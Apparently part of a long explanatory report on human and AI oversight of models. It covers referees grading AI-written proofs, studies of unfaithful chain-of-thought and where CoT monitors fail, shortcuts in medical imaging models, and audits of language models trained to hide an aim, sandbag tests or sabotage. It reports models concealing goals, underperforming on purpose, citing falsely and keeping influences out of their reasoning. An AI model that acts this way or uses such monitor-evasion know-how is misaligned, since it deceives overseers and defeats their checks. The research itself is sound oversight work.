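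Everyone could see a major gap in the solution, but the referees debated whether to ask for major revisions or reject it, which depended on whether anyone could fill the gap. They thought the claim was probably true and spent a lot of time thinking about how to prove it. They came up with some ideas but agreed that a proof would take substantial work. The editors rejected the solution. A more careful reading would not have settled the referees' disagreement, because it was about mathematics that nobody had yet done. Checking a proof this way can also take a lot of specialists' time, since several of them may have to work on a research problem because of a false citation that took a moment to write.

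Sometimes one referee noticed something that another did not mention. Two referees read a solution to a problem in computability theory, the study of what computers can and cannot compute. One asked for minor revisions because some statements were hard to understand. The other called the solution essentially flawless but pointed out that a passage explaining the strategy for the rest of the proof was "at best misleading and at worst simply a false description". No step depended on the passage, and all the technical details were correct.

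The argument was valid, but the explanation of how it worked was false. The referee could catch the problem by comparing the explanation with the written argument. An overseer can't check an unfaithful trace this way, because it doesn't show the model's actual reasoning.

The referees also raised at least one false alarm. One referee found a step in a geometry solution unclear, but further analysis showed that it followed immediately from a formula in some linear algebra textbooks.

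### Recognising a borrowed proof

That geometry problem came from Richard Schwartz, who had recently settled an old question about how short a paper Möbius band can be. The new problem was a variant that nobody could answer just by quoting his theorem. Three of the four systems solved it by adapting Schwartz's published proof. One solution followed the paper line by line in places and reused its terminology and its labels B, T, D and H without citing it. A second used the same labels and cited two older authors, but not Schwartz. One of the second solution's referees, evidently Schwartz himself, wrote of the missing citation, "it is pretty shocking that mine is not".

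The proofs were correct, so checking their steps would not have exposed the borrowing, but someone who knew the paper could see it from the text alone. This suggests that catching an unfaithful trace doesn't always take knowledge of models, since a subject specialist could tell a good deal here about what the models had relied on. It works only when the source is distinctive and the reader knows it. In the computability problem, a referee suspected that a solution had drawn on particular earlier papers but could say only that this was "reasonably likely".

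The same fault had appeared in February. In Silicon Reckoner's *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*, the contributor of one problem says two AI solutions used a published technique without citing it. The contributor's own proof did not use the technique, and the contributor says the only clue was the similarity between the two solutions.

### What nobody measured

First Proof tested AI systems, so it provides little direct evidence about how good the referees were. Nobody planted errors for them to find, so we can't calculate what fraction they would catch. Because no novices read the same solutions for comparison, the remark that a non-expert would struggle with the equilibrium error is an informed opinion, though a plausible one.

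The referees also had help that an overseer may not have. The contributors already had proofs that another expert had checked, and at least some of the referees had evidently seen them. According to one report on Guth's problem, a solution had some of the ideas in the author's proof but not the most novel one. A referee can much more easily notice that a solution skips the hard step after seeing a proof that includes it. On an unsolved problem, a referee would have to use experience with similar problems to judge where the difficulty lies.

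Even so, the referees did more than compare each solution with the known proof. All three referees of another solution to the equilibrium problem rated it essentially flawless, although its argument differed from the contributors' proof and established a somewhat stronger result along the way.

### October: fewer wrong proofs

By the third round, the best systems had improved considerably. First Proof (2026) reports that the harness ProofCouncil solved nine of ten new problems. In June, its solutions to six problems had passed, and it had produced nothing for a seventh because of a technical fault. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, one of the models that ProofCouncil uses, solved seven on its own. Its ten attempts cost $36 in total, while grading the five systems' solutions took 30 specialists two days.

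According to First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026), the referees again didn't know which system had written each proof, but this time they scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. A wrong proof could score below zero for correctness, while a blank or an admitted partial result scored zero. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Solvers to Research* that this makes the burden of reading a wrong proof part of the test. The scale ran from −1 to 1, and an average of at least 0.5 counted as correct, according to Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*. The nine proofs that passed were therefore not necessarily flawless.

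Suppose a right proof scores 1, a wrong one −1, and a blank 0. A system whose proof has a probability q of being right can expect to score q − (1 − q), or 2q − 1, by submitting it, which is better than leaving a blank only if q is above one half. Anthropic's entry, Siege, submitted nothing for five of the ten problems, and its proofs passed for three of the other five.

Someone with less time to read could set a larger penalty. If a wrong proof loses k points, submitting a proof raises the expected score only when q, its chance of being right, is greater than k/(k + 1), so a penalty of 9 would discourage any proof with less than a 90% chance of being right. But this assumes that the referees find the error. A wrong proof earns the same score as a right one if they miss the error, so developers who tuned a system to such scores might end up with fewer errors but ones that are harder to find.

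Exposition remained weak. About a third of ProofCouncil's solutions averaged negative scores for it, and only four received full marks. Citations had improved, but the referees judged them adequate in only seven of ProofCouncil's ten solutions and four of GPT-6 Astra's.

Scoring exposition separately makes sense because the quality of the writing was a poor guide to correctness in June. The matroid solution was lucid but lacked its crucial step. A solution to a lattice problem was correct, yet one referee called it "quite difficult to check line-by-line". Referees of a topology solution agreed that its arguments were correct but that it fell below publication standards.

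As wrong proofs become rarer, each remaining error seems likely to be harder to find. A harness that checks its own work removes the mistakes its models can recognise, so those that remain may be the ones only a specialist would notice. Referees may also read less suspiciously when they expect one proof in ten to be wrong than when they expect half to be. But referees with fewer bad proofs to read can spend longer on each proof, and they now know to look hard at any difficult step described as standard, which could make the remaining errors easier to find. First Proof has not measured which effect is stronger.

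Even if referees caught a smaller share of wrong proofs, fewer might get past them if models produced fewer wrong proofs to begin with. In June, 22 of the 39 solutions failed, or about 56%. At that rate, a referee who caught 80% of the wrong proofs would let about 11 through in every 100 submitted. If only 10 in 100 were wrong and the referee caught half of them, 5 would get through. These catch rates are invented, and the October problems and marking differed from June's, so the real numbers could be quite different. Mathematicians might also come to rely on proofs that had passed, and so be slower to suspect one of the five wrong ones.

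## Experiments on whether readers know which written steps a model used

A referee who finds no mistake in a model's proof can call it valid, but can't conclude that it is faithful, meaning that the model relied on the steps it wrote. Researchers test this by interfering with the model, for example by deleting a sentence from its trace and checking whether it then writes something different. They can then use the results to score the judgments of people who have only read the trace.

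Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, ran the most direct test of this kind. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, solved 15 school arithmetic problems. The researchers then removed one sentence from a model's written reasoning and had the model regenerate a later sentence. Another AI model rated how closely the new sentence matched the original in meaning. The researchers took a rating of 2 or less out of 10 to mean that the deleted sentence had influenced the later one, and a rating of 8 or more to mean that it had not. They ignored ratings in between. The models always wrote their most probable continuation, so random variation could not cause a change.

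Eighty people with at least a bachelor's degree each answered 50 questions. Each question showed a model's reasoning up to a target sentence and marked four earlier sentences, only one of which had influenced the target. As a hint, it also showed how the target would have begun without the influential sentence. Participants chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and scores ranged from 12% to 48%. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, since participants could earn a bonus and spent an average of 52 seconds on each question. Taking longer did not make an answer more accurate.

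On half of the questions, at least 50% of readers chose the same sentence, but that sentence was the right one only about 40% of the time. An overseer who went with the majority would therefore still be wrong more often than right.

Accuracy depended more on which model wrote the trace than on anything about the reader. Readers were right 37.8% of the time on DeepSeek-R1's traces and 20.9% on Qwen-3's. The second figure is below chance, so whatever readers looked for in Qwen-3's traces tended to lead them away from the right sentence. There were only about 25 questions per model, so a different selection might have narrowed the gap.

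### When the influential step is a filler phrase

One question concerns James, who runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The trace opens with a remark that James is doing sprints (option A), followed by a restatement of the problem, including the 60 metres (B). It continues with "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" (C), a proposal to understand the components (D), and a sentence about the number of sprints. The target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters."

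The correct answer is C, although B seems the natural choice because it contains the distance. Without the filler phrase, the model wrote a sentence beginning "So first, maybe I should find".

Deleting B made no difference, presumably because the model could still read the 60 metres in the problem. Deleting a sentence shows that a model relied on a fact only if the model can't get the fact from somewhere else, and traces are repetitive. In another question, the target multiplied Seattle's 20 sheep by 4, so at least half of the readers chose a sentence saying that Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle. But the trace repeated that sentence's content just before the target, and the right option was the sentence giving Seattle's 20 sheep. A reader looking for repetition might have answered correctly, but the problem also gave the 20 sheep, so repetition can't be the whole explanation.

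Some of these influences may be slight. In a third question, the model works out that 16 glasses cost $64, then writes "Wait, is that right?" The sentence that influenced this step is the first in the trace, "Okay, let's see." Without it, the model went on to state the total. The phrase may have set a hesitant tone for the whole trace. Or the model may have been almost equally likely to check its work or finish. If deleting the phrase lowered the chance of checking from 51% to 49%, a model that always writes its most probable continuation would switch from checking to finishing, and the test would record a strong influence.

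Levy and colleagues think a trace can be treated as an explanation only if people can identify these influences, which seems too strict for an overseer's purposes. An overseer who wants to know why the model answered 540 metres needs to know whether it got there by multiplying 3, 3 and 60, but not what prompted it to restate a distance. The study also measured influence on the next sentence, not on the final answer, and some of that influence is on wording more than on reasons. Still, the study shows that people's sense of how one sentence led to another is a poor guide to what the model did.

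### What the scores say about expertise

The 37 participants with a background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics scored 28%, and the other 31 scored 30%. Given the size of these groups, the true advantage of such a background is unlikely to be more than two or three percentage points. Having a master's degree, using AI often or having seen reasoning traces before made no measurable difference. People who expected to do well did no better than the others.

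Levy and colleagues conclude that skill in logical or critical thinking would not help, because the difficulty comes from differences between how humans and machines use language. This goes further than their evidence, since they did not recruit anyone for knowledge of how language models work, and their problems used only school arithmetic, which cannot test whether mathematical expertise helps. Their result suggests that a general education and everyday familiarity with AI do not prepare people for this task, but it does not show how well an interpretability researcher would do.

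Some readers may also have been better than others. If everyone had the same 29% chance of answering each question correctly, scores would have a standard deviation of about 6.4 points, but the actual figure was 8.6. The better readers could not be identified from their questionnaire answers.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* measures the importance of steps without deleting any. From each point in a trace, the researchers had the model finish the problem 50 times and counted how often it reached its original answer. They counted a step as consequential if it changed that share by more than ten percentage points. In one geometry problem, the model wrote two similar lines suggesting that it might have made an error. The first made no difference, but the second led it to find a wrong sign in the position of a point and raised its chance of reaching the right answer from about 52% to 94%.

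The readers in this study were AI models. The best one tested without special training scored about a ninth of the maximum that measurement noise allowed. Training helped, but mostly with traces that ended in a wrong answer. In those traces, 55% to 60% of the steps that trained readers ranked in the top 0.5% for importance were consequential. In traces with a right answer, 8% to 16% were, which is still better than chance because only about 2% of all steps were consequential. The researchers suggest that traces with wrong answers may be easier partly because the model often invents the answer in the final step, where a reader can guess that something important happened. An overseer worried about right answers reached for wrong reasons would need to judge the traces on which the trained readers did worse.

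Sometimes the correct answer is that the model used none of the written steps. The same researchers asked a small model who was in the wrong in a series of personal disputes. When the prompt didn't suggest an answer, 58% of the model's traces contained at least one consequential step, compared with 15% when it did. *Reasoning Theater*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, studied larger models, including a version of DeepSeek-R1 that Levy and colleagues also used. The researchers predicted a model's final answer from its internal activity, or cut the trace short and forced the model to answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites this work as evidence that a model can keep writing long after it has settled on its answer.

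### How often traces leave out what mattered

In 2023, before today's reasoning models, Miles Turpin and colleagues found that models would adopt an answer suggested in the prompt without ever mentioning the suggestion. Such planted hints are artificial, and models have changed a great deal since then. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for misleading reasoning traces in response to naturally worded questions and found some, though they were rare. It recommends using traces to flag unreliable answers, but not to certify that an answer is well justified.

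The most careful recent evidence comes from Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*. They gave models patients' records and asked for a diagnosis from a list of ten thyroid conditions. Then they removed one entry, such as the patient's sex, and had the model diagnose the same patient again. They sampled at least a thousand traces in cases where the effect of the removal looked large enough to measure.

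Suppose a model makes the right diagnosis 50% of the time with the entry and 40% without it. Of every 50 right diagnoses, about 40 would have happened anyway, so at least 10, or a fifth, depended on the entry. In symbols, with p₁ for the success rate with the entry and p₀ for the rate without it, the minimum share is

(p₁ − p₀) / p₁ = (0.5 − 0.4) / 0.5 = 0.2.

For a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters, the minimum share averaged 19% for the patient's sex and 24% for an entry about thyroxine, a thyroid hormone. The model almost never gave either one as a reason in its traces. These averages cover only patients for whom the entry raised the success rate by more than eight points.

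Bürger and colleagues chose cases in which the model almost never got the diagnosis right without writing a trace, which ruled out the possibility that it had decided first and written its reasons afterward. Adding the patient's sex only at the point where the model settled on its answer produced about 7% of the full effect. The patient's sex therefore seems to have influenced the answer mostly by slightly shifting the written reasoning, without appearing there as a reason.

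A doctor might well consider a patient's sex relevant to thyroid disease, so relying on it isn't necessarily wrong. But a prejudice against some group of patients could affect a diagnosis in the same way, and a doctor who read the trace would see only reasoning that looks medically sound.

Models seem to find it harder to leave more elaborate influences out of their written reasoning. *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* describes an experiment with simple hints, which stated a wrong answer beside the question, and complex hints, which gave a rule from which the model had to work the answer out. Models sometimes followed the simple hints without mentioning them. They rarely followed the complex hints, and when they did, they reasoned about them openly. Yeadon and colleagues mention a similar result from the MonitorBench benchmark, where monitoring worked better when an extra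 condition shaped the intermediate reasoning than when a cue mainly affected the final answer.

*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*, from METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, compares a trace to a scratchpad that a model uses when a task needs memory or planning. It argues that safety work may not need a faithful account of every mental step. On this view, a plan to sabotage a large project would probably appear in the trace, because the model would need to work it out there. Bürger and colleagues likewise expect an influence to become visible if the model has to devote enough consecutive steps to it. A model doesn't need to work out a small bias in this way, so an overseer has less reason to expect it in the text.

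### One trace, different readers

How much a trace reveals also depends on who reads it. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring a model's traces can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs. The underlying paper, *Monitoring Monitorability* by Guan, Wang and colleagues, defines monitorability as how well a monitor can predict some property of the model's behaviour, so the same trace can be easy for one reader to monitor and impossible for another.

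Several of the stronger monitors that read Yeadon and colleagues' physics traces did better without the right answer than weaker monitors did with it. Yeadon and colleagues also cite a study by Andres Algaba and colleagues (2026) on predicting whether a model's answer is correct. In that study, how much a trace or its summary helped depended substantially on the reader's strength and on whether the reader could see the original prompt. Both studies are about judging correctness, so a strong reader in them is one who can check the work. Neither tests whether that reader could tell what the model had relied on.

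Long traces are a particular problem for weaker readers. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) cites evidence that wordy traces make weak models worse at oversight, and tests legibility by having a weaker model take over a stronger one's half-finished trace. In a small study described in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), people looking for errors also found long traces overwhelming, and lost track of the reasoning when the model corrected itself. Some started with the plan, some with the key assumptions, and one with the repetitive passages. Several resorted to searching the web or relying on what they already knew.

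A summary would spare them some of this, but *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) warns that a provider who summarises a trace may remove its hesitations and self-corrections and make it seem more coherent than it was. The paper argues this but does not measure it. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, steps in which the model dealt with its own uncertainty were among the most likely to be consequential when the answer was right. A summary could therefore leave out the steps that an overseer most needs.

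### Reading a trace and running it again

*When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short*, a project by Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues, sets nine tasks that involve analysing a reasoning trace. Both human reviewers and leading AI monitors often did no better than chance on them. In one task, the reader sees part of a trace and predicts whether the model is about to stop reasoning. The correct answer was yes in half of the cases, but one version of the AI monitor predicted yes every time. The researchers chose tasks on which an AI reader had done poorly, so these results don't show how often reading a trace fails in general.

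The text still contained some of the missing information. A simple program that weighs how often words occur, trained on labelled examples, did better than the AI monitors on unfamiliar material, averaged over the seven main tasks. People might also learn such signals if someone told them after each trace whether they had been right. Kahneman and Klein think intuition needs this kind of quick feedback. Nobody appears to have tried this with Levy and colleagues' questions, although their method could supply the answers.

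Close reading can therefore give an overseer good grounds for suspicion, as it did for the mathematician who recognised a borrowed proof. But it can't show that a model used the steps it wrote, because "divide top and bottom by 16" reads the same whether or not the model did the division. Even an expert in fractions or in models can't tell from the text alone which happened.

An overseer with access to the model can look for that difference by changing the input and running the model again, which takes both medical and statistical knowledge. A doctor is better placed than an engineer to suspect that the model relied on the patient's sex, and so to think of removing it. Someone also has to know that two runs prove very little. If removing an entry lowers the success rate from 50% to 40%, an overseer needs nearly 400 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the drop. Even then, as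 Bürger and colleagues stress, the experiment shows that some of the right diagnoses depended on the entry, but not which ones.

Many overseers will have only a single trace and no way to run the experiment, so they need developers to publish how faithful a model's traces tend to be. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes four indicators that developers could disclose, including faithfulness. Its audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none discloses all four.

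## Case reports of hidden shortcuts and hidden aims

In a few well-documented cases, investigators discovered that a model relied on an illegitimate basis. They had much more to work with than a single trace, because they could read the model's rules, find out where its training data came from, or look inside the network. The older cases involve models that predict a risk or classify an image and write no reasoning. Although those models are dated, it is still useful to know who noticed the problem and how.

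### The pneumonia model that favoured asthma patients

In the mid-1990s, a large research project trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one set of patients, a network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard statistical method. The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died as higher risk than a random patient who survived, so guessing gives 0.5.

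Another model was less accurate but consisted of rules that people could read. According to one of its rules, pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which lowered their death rate below that of other pneumonia patients. The rule described the records correctly but was dangerous as a guide to admission, because it favoured sending home the kind of patients who had survived thanks to intensive care.

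Someone with little medical knowledge could find the rule odd, but explaining it requires knowing how hospitals treat asthma patients. The project included clinicians, according to an interview with Caruana in NCMJ, a medical journal. But that knowledge was useful only because one of the models was readable. A doctor looking at the neural network's output for a single asthma patient would have seen a fairly low score with no explanation.

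The researchers assumed that the network had learned the same pattern. They knew how to repair that fault, but they rejected the network because they couldn't tell what else it had learned. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also got aggressive treatment, the network might have rated them as low risk too. They chose logistic regression instead, which had also learned that asthma lowered risk, but a person could correct this by changing one number.

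Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of readable model on records of the project's patients. The model adds up separate contributions from each feature, such as age, and from a few pairs of features, and people can inspect each contribution as a graph. It scored 0.857, slightly better than logistic regression at 0.843, and it found the asthma pattern again. It also rated patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain as lower risk, and the researchers suspected that these patients had received earlier or more aggressive care. Some graphs made sense only to someone who knew how the records worked. For example, the records listed a heart rate of zero for 91% of patients, because zero meant that the rate was normal or that nobody had measured it.

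Whether the model is wrong to rely on asthma depends on what the prediction is for. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, points out that the unrepaired model suits a health insurer, which wants to predict what will happen to patients under their usual care. A doctor deciding whether to provide that care needs a different model. An overseer who understands both the medicine and the graphs could therefore still misjudge the model if they don't know how the hospital meant to use it.

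### X-ray models that recognised the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a neural network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The network had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two institutions but only 0.815 on images from Indiana.

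Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai images (34.2%) than in the NIH images (1.2%). Someone who labelled every Mount Sinai image as pneumonia and every NIH image as clear, without examining the lungs, would catch 91% of the pneumonia cases and correctly clear 80% of the other images. Their balanced accuracy would be about 0.86. A network trained to identify where an image came from was correct for more than 99.9% of the images from each hospital. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right, but most regions of an image were enough to identify the hospital without it.

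The researchers then tested whether a pneumonia network would exploit such clues. They built training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at Mount Sinai and the NIH. When the rate was 5% at both, the network scored 0.739 on images from those two institutions and 0.732 on images from Indiana. Changing the rates to 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH made the hospital a better clue, and the network's score rose to 0.899 on images from the two institutions but fell to 0.641 on images from Indiana.

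Catching the shortcut here depended on knowing where the images came from. A network could perfectly distinguish Mount Sinai's inpatient images from its emergency-department images. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital's system stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. A radiologist looking for disease has little reason to think about who made the scanner. Several of the researchers worked in medical departments, including radiology, yet they write that these features "only became apparent to us after manual image review".

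In 2020, AI researchers and radiologists reported that neural networks could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) noticed that in the training data for many of these networks, all the COVID-19 images came from one source and all the other images came from another, so any consistent difference between the sources perfectly predicted which images were labeled COVID-19. When they trained networks the same way and tested them on images from elsewhere, the networks lost half of their predictive performance.

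To find out what the networks were using, the researchers made saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a prediction. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted left-right markers, arrows and the edges of the image. The researchers then swapped markers between COVID-19 images and the others, which changed the predictions more than swapping random patches of the same size. The swap works on the same principle as deleting a sentence from a reasoning trace.

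The researchers themselves expected a second collection of images, all from one region of Spain, to contain fewer shortcuts, but networks trained on it also did much worse on outside images. Testing at a new hospital doesn't catch every shortcut either. In both collections, patients were positioned differently in COVID-19 images than in the others, so a network that relied on positioning could pass the outside test, much as the pupil's cancelling trick gives the right answer for 19/95.

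### Doctors and generated images

DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023) later gave doctors a better way to see what a classifier responds to. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, they examined five AI systems that judge whether a skin lesion is melanoma. For each system, they trained an image generator to make two altered versions of a photograph, one that the system called benign and one that it called malignant. Two dermatologists independently compared thousands of these pairs, in random order and without knowing the system's verdicts, and wrote down what differed. They were describing changes that had altered a system's output, which doctors cannot do when they have only a model's written rationales to mark.

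All five systems relied partly on features that dermatologists use, such as dark pigmentation, but some also responded to hair or to the pinkness of the surrounding skin. The lead author says in the Allen School's *More than skin deep* (2024) that pinkness could reflect the lighting or the camera's colour balance. The researchers checked this by shifting the colours of 20,260 images. Making the images pinker pushed one system towards "benign" and another towards "malignant".

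The dermatologists also said which image in each pair looked more like melanoma. The system that agreed with them most closely was not the most accurate, so a doctor who chose a system because its judgements seemed familiar could have chosen a less accurate one. The researchers acknowledge that the method may miss patterns peculiar to AI, because doctors can record only differences that they notice and can put into words.

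Spotting a shortcut in a medical imaging model sometimes takes knowledge from outside medicine. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (Lang and Cole-Lewis, 2024) describes a Google project in which a panel that included clinicians and social scientists reviewed generated images. One model predicted blood haemoglobin from photographs of the eye, and thicker eyeliner went with lower predictions, probably because women wear more make-up than men and tend to have less haemoglobin. Another model, which predicted race from chest X-rays, seemed to respond to the position of the collarbone. The collarbone's apparent position depends on whether the patient was standing or in a hospital bed, and the racial mix of those two groups differed. Lang and Cole-Lewis treat such findings as hypotheses, since an association in the images doesn't establish a cause.

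The generated images have kept improving. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* (2025), eye specialists could hardly tell generated retinal images from real ones. More realistic images are easier for a specialist to interpret, but researchers still need something like the colour test to confirm that the classifier uses a difference the specialist has seen.

### Explanations without a suspicion

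In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether people given a good explanation of a model can find its shortcuts. The 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, looked at models that identified dog breeds, some of which relied on a planted shortcut. They rated how likely they were to recommend each model, from 1 ("Definitely Not") to 5 ("Definitely"). The researchers warned one group, but not the other, that there might be shortcuts. The table gives the median ratings.

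| What participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Shortcut model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions and a heat map of important regions | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions and the importance of named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Predictions and the most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

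Only people who had both the warning and the list of concepts tended to reject the shortcut model. Unwarned people who saw an explanation gave it a median rating of 3 instead of 4, but 3 is the middle of the scale, and an overseer who feels neutral about a defective model may well let it through. The warning also seems to have lowered trust in the sound model, whose median rating was a point lower among warned people in two of the four rows. Medians on a five-point scale are crude, but among people who saw only predictions, those who were warned rated the sound model lower than unwarned people did and the shortcut model no lower.

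Separate tests on X-rays help explain why prior suspicion matters so much. The researchers trained a model to rely on a hospital tag in X-rays of children's hands. When an X-ray had no tag, the heat maps didn't reveal that the model relied on one, so an engineer would have to suspect the tag before choosing the right images to examine. When the tag was present, the heat maps tended to highlight it even for a model that ignored it. Reliance on a blurred background was hard to detect even for someone looking for it. Adebayo and colleagues add that deciding whether a cue is illegitimate ultimately takes knowledge of the subject.

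*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to score explanation methods when nobody knows the shortcut in advance, and reaches the more hopeful conclusion that some of them may help. However, an explanation can contain the necessary information without a person being able to recognise it. The researchers who exposed the COVID-19 networks also used heat maps, but they already had reason to be suspicious because they knew how other teams had assembled the data, and they then tested what the maps suggested.

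### Auditing a language model with a hidden aim

The medical models learned shortcuts by accident, but in 2025 Anthropic deliberately trained a language model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams of researchers to find it. The aim was to exploit flaws in the systems that score a model's answers during training. For example, the model named Python variables in a style that most Python programmers avoid. Anthropic also trained the model to conceal the aim when asked about it directly.

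VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* reports that three of the teams had a sample of the model's training data and its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Those three found the aim. The fourth could only send the model messages and did not find it. All four teams were made up of researchers, so the result suggests that access matters a great deal even to people with the right background. But only one team had less access, and its members may have been less skilful or less lucky.

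An AI agent later attempted the same task with tools for chatting with the model, analysing data and inspecting the network. According to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, it succeeded in 13% of attempts and tended to fixate on its early hypotheses, much as the chess players kept looking back at the familiar checkmate. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

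The four teams investigated only one model, which had a hidden aim, so the exercise couldn't measure false alarms. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) included innocent models alongside ones that sandbagged, meaning they hid an ability by underperforming on tests. One team trained two sandbaggers and three innocent models, and gave the innocent ones harmless oddities that might arouse suspicion. A second team of three or four people then spent 160 person-hours trying to identify the sandbaggers. They caught one of the two and wrongly accused all three innocent models. After another 80 hours, in which they could also retrain the models, they had classified two of the five correctly.

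A test by Anthropic in January 2026 went much better. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a person working with an AI auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage the company and cleared two harmless ones.

| Exercise | Investigators | Flawed models found | Sound models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden aim, 2025 | Three teams with weights and training data | 1 of 1 by each team | None included |
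| Hidden aim, 2025 | One team that could only send messages | 0 of 1 | None included |
| Sandbagging, 2025, before retraining | One team | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| Open sabotage, 2026 | One person with an AI agent | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |

The saboteurs had no training in concealment, whereas the people who built the sandbagging models were trying to defeat the investigators. This difference probably matters more than what the investigators knew. Models with accidental flaws might be easier to catch than the sandbagging models, but a capable model that hides its aims for its own reasons could be harder to catch.

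These exercises involved too few models and investigators to give a reliable rate. A larger test used an AI agent as the investigator. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation, and trained them not to confess. The agent had ten guesses about each model and succeeded if any of them was right. It succeeded 35.5% of the time by chatting with the model, and 58.0% with the most useful extra tool, which ran the model on many varied pieces of unfinished text. Tools for looking inside the network helped with some models, but they helped less overall than the best tools that used only the model's output.

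Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce good evidence without helping the agent succeed. Sometimes the agent hardly used the tool, sometimes it couldn't separate the evidence from noise, and sometimes it had the evidence but failed to form the right hypothesis. Adebayo's unwarned participants may have had a similar difficulty. Human specialists might be better at forming the right hypothesis, but AuditBench didn't test any.

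False alarms remain a serious problem for automated auditors. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), an AI auditor read answers from a Llama model that had no planted aim. The auditor correctly cleared the model in only 8% of cases when the model's instructions forbade it to deny having a goal, and in about half of cases under two other sets of instructions. When the auditor was wrong, it usually reported a vague goal that the model had made up, such as keeping users engaged. An experienced overseer might learn to discount a reported goal that would fit almost any model.

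Auditors have also begun to find things that nobody planted. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that translates a model's internal states into ordinary sentences. Anthropic used it before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. AI agents also used the tool to uncover the aim of a deliberately misaligned model without seeing its training data, so it could help auditors who lack the access that the three successful teams had in 2025. But the tool's training doesn't directly reward faithful explanations, so the researchers checked their findings with independent methods. Other users would need the skill to do the same.

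### Shortcuts that experts missed

Cases like these are published because somebody found the problem, but the pneumonia project shows how easily people can miss a shortcut even when they are looking for one. In AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana says the 1990s network had probably also learned that chest pain and heart disease lowered a patient's risk. Nobody realised this at the time because the readable model had no rules about either. The clinicians knew enough to object, but they didn't see those two patterns until a new kind of model revealed them about 20 years later.

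The COVID-19 networks are another example, since radiologists were among the people who had reported that such systems worked. We know about their mistake only because other researchers checked. Experts who found four shortcuts would have a hit rate of 80% if they missed one and 4% if they missed 96, but the published cases would look the same. We can also learn little about false alarms from those cases, because a doctor who suspects a cue that turns out not to matter has no discovery to publish.

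The shortcuts that people report may also be unusually easy to recognise. Asthma, eyeliner and a metal token sound absurd as soon as someone names them. A specialist who found a subtler one, such as the patient's sex in the thyroid diagnoses, might still mistake it for reasonable medicine.

Exercises with planted aims avoid part of this problem because the organisers know how many aims they planted. But *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that results can vary greatly with how researchers planted a behaviour, and that tools that help find planted behaviours may not help with natural ones. To estimate how often experts miss natural shortcuts, researchers would have to take a random sample of the models that experts approved and investigate each far more thoroughly than the experts did.

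## Experiments with overseers who know less than the model

Specialists did most of the checking in the studies described so far, and even they missed a lot. As models improve, more overseers will have to judge claims without knowing the subject, like Goldman's novice.

To study overseers who know less than the model, researchers use a design called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. People who know less than the model about a subject judge its answers with some form of help, and people who know more then score those judgments. Most experiments replace these experts with questions whose answers the researchers already know. This makes scoring easier, but it measures only whether the overseer reached the right answer.

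### Debates about a story the judge hasn't read

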